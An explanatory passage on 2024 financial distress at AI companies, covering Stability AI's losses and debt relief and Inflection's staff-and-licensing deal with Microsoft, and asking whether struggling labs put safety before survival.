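Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, came close to running out of money. According to press reports, it lost more than $30 million in the first quarter of 2024 on revenue of less than $5 million, and owed nearly $100 million to cloud companies and others. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March, and the company laid off about a tenth of its staff in April.

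In June, new investors put in about $80 million. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from another $300 million of future commitments. A deal like this can solve debt overhang, because without the debt relief most of the new money might have gone to old creditors.

Stability AI released a new version of its image generator that same month. Many users complained that it drew deformed human bodies, and some blamed the removal of nude images from the training data. If they were right, Stability AI kept a safety measure that made its product worse when it badly needed customers. The measure may also have protected it from lawsuits and bad publicity, so keeping it doesn't prove that the company put safety before survival.

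Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, is a less clear case of distress. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, but it had no obvious way to earn enough to keep up with much richer rivals. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models, and Inflection's investors got back somewhat more than they put in. The remaining company switched to selling AI to businesses.

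Stability AI mostly cut costs and renegotiated its debts, while Inflection in effect sold its team. Neither is known to have bet its remaining money on a risky project. Later in 2024, Adept made a deal similar to Inflection's with Amazon, and Character.AI made one with Google. A struggling AI company could often find a rich buyer for its staff, which made gambling less attractive. Anthropic and OpenAI would be much harder to rescue this way, because few buyers could take on hundreds of billions of dollars of computing contracts along with the researchers.
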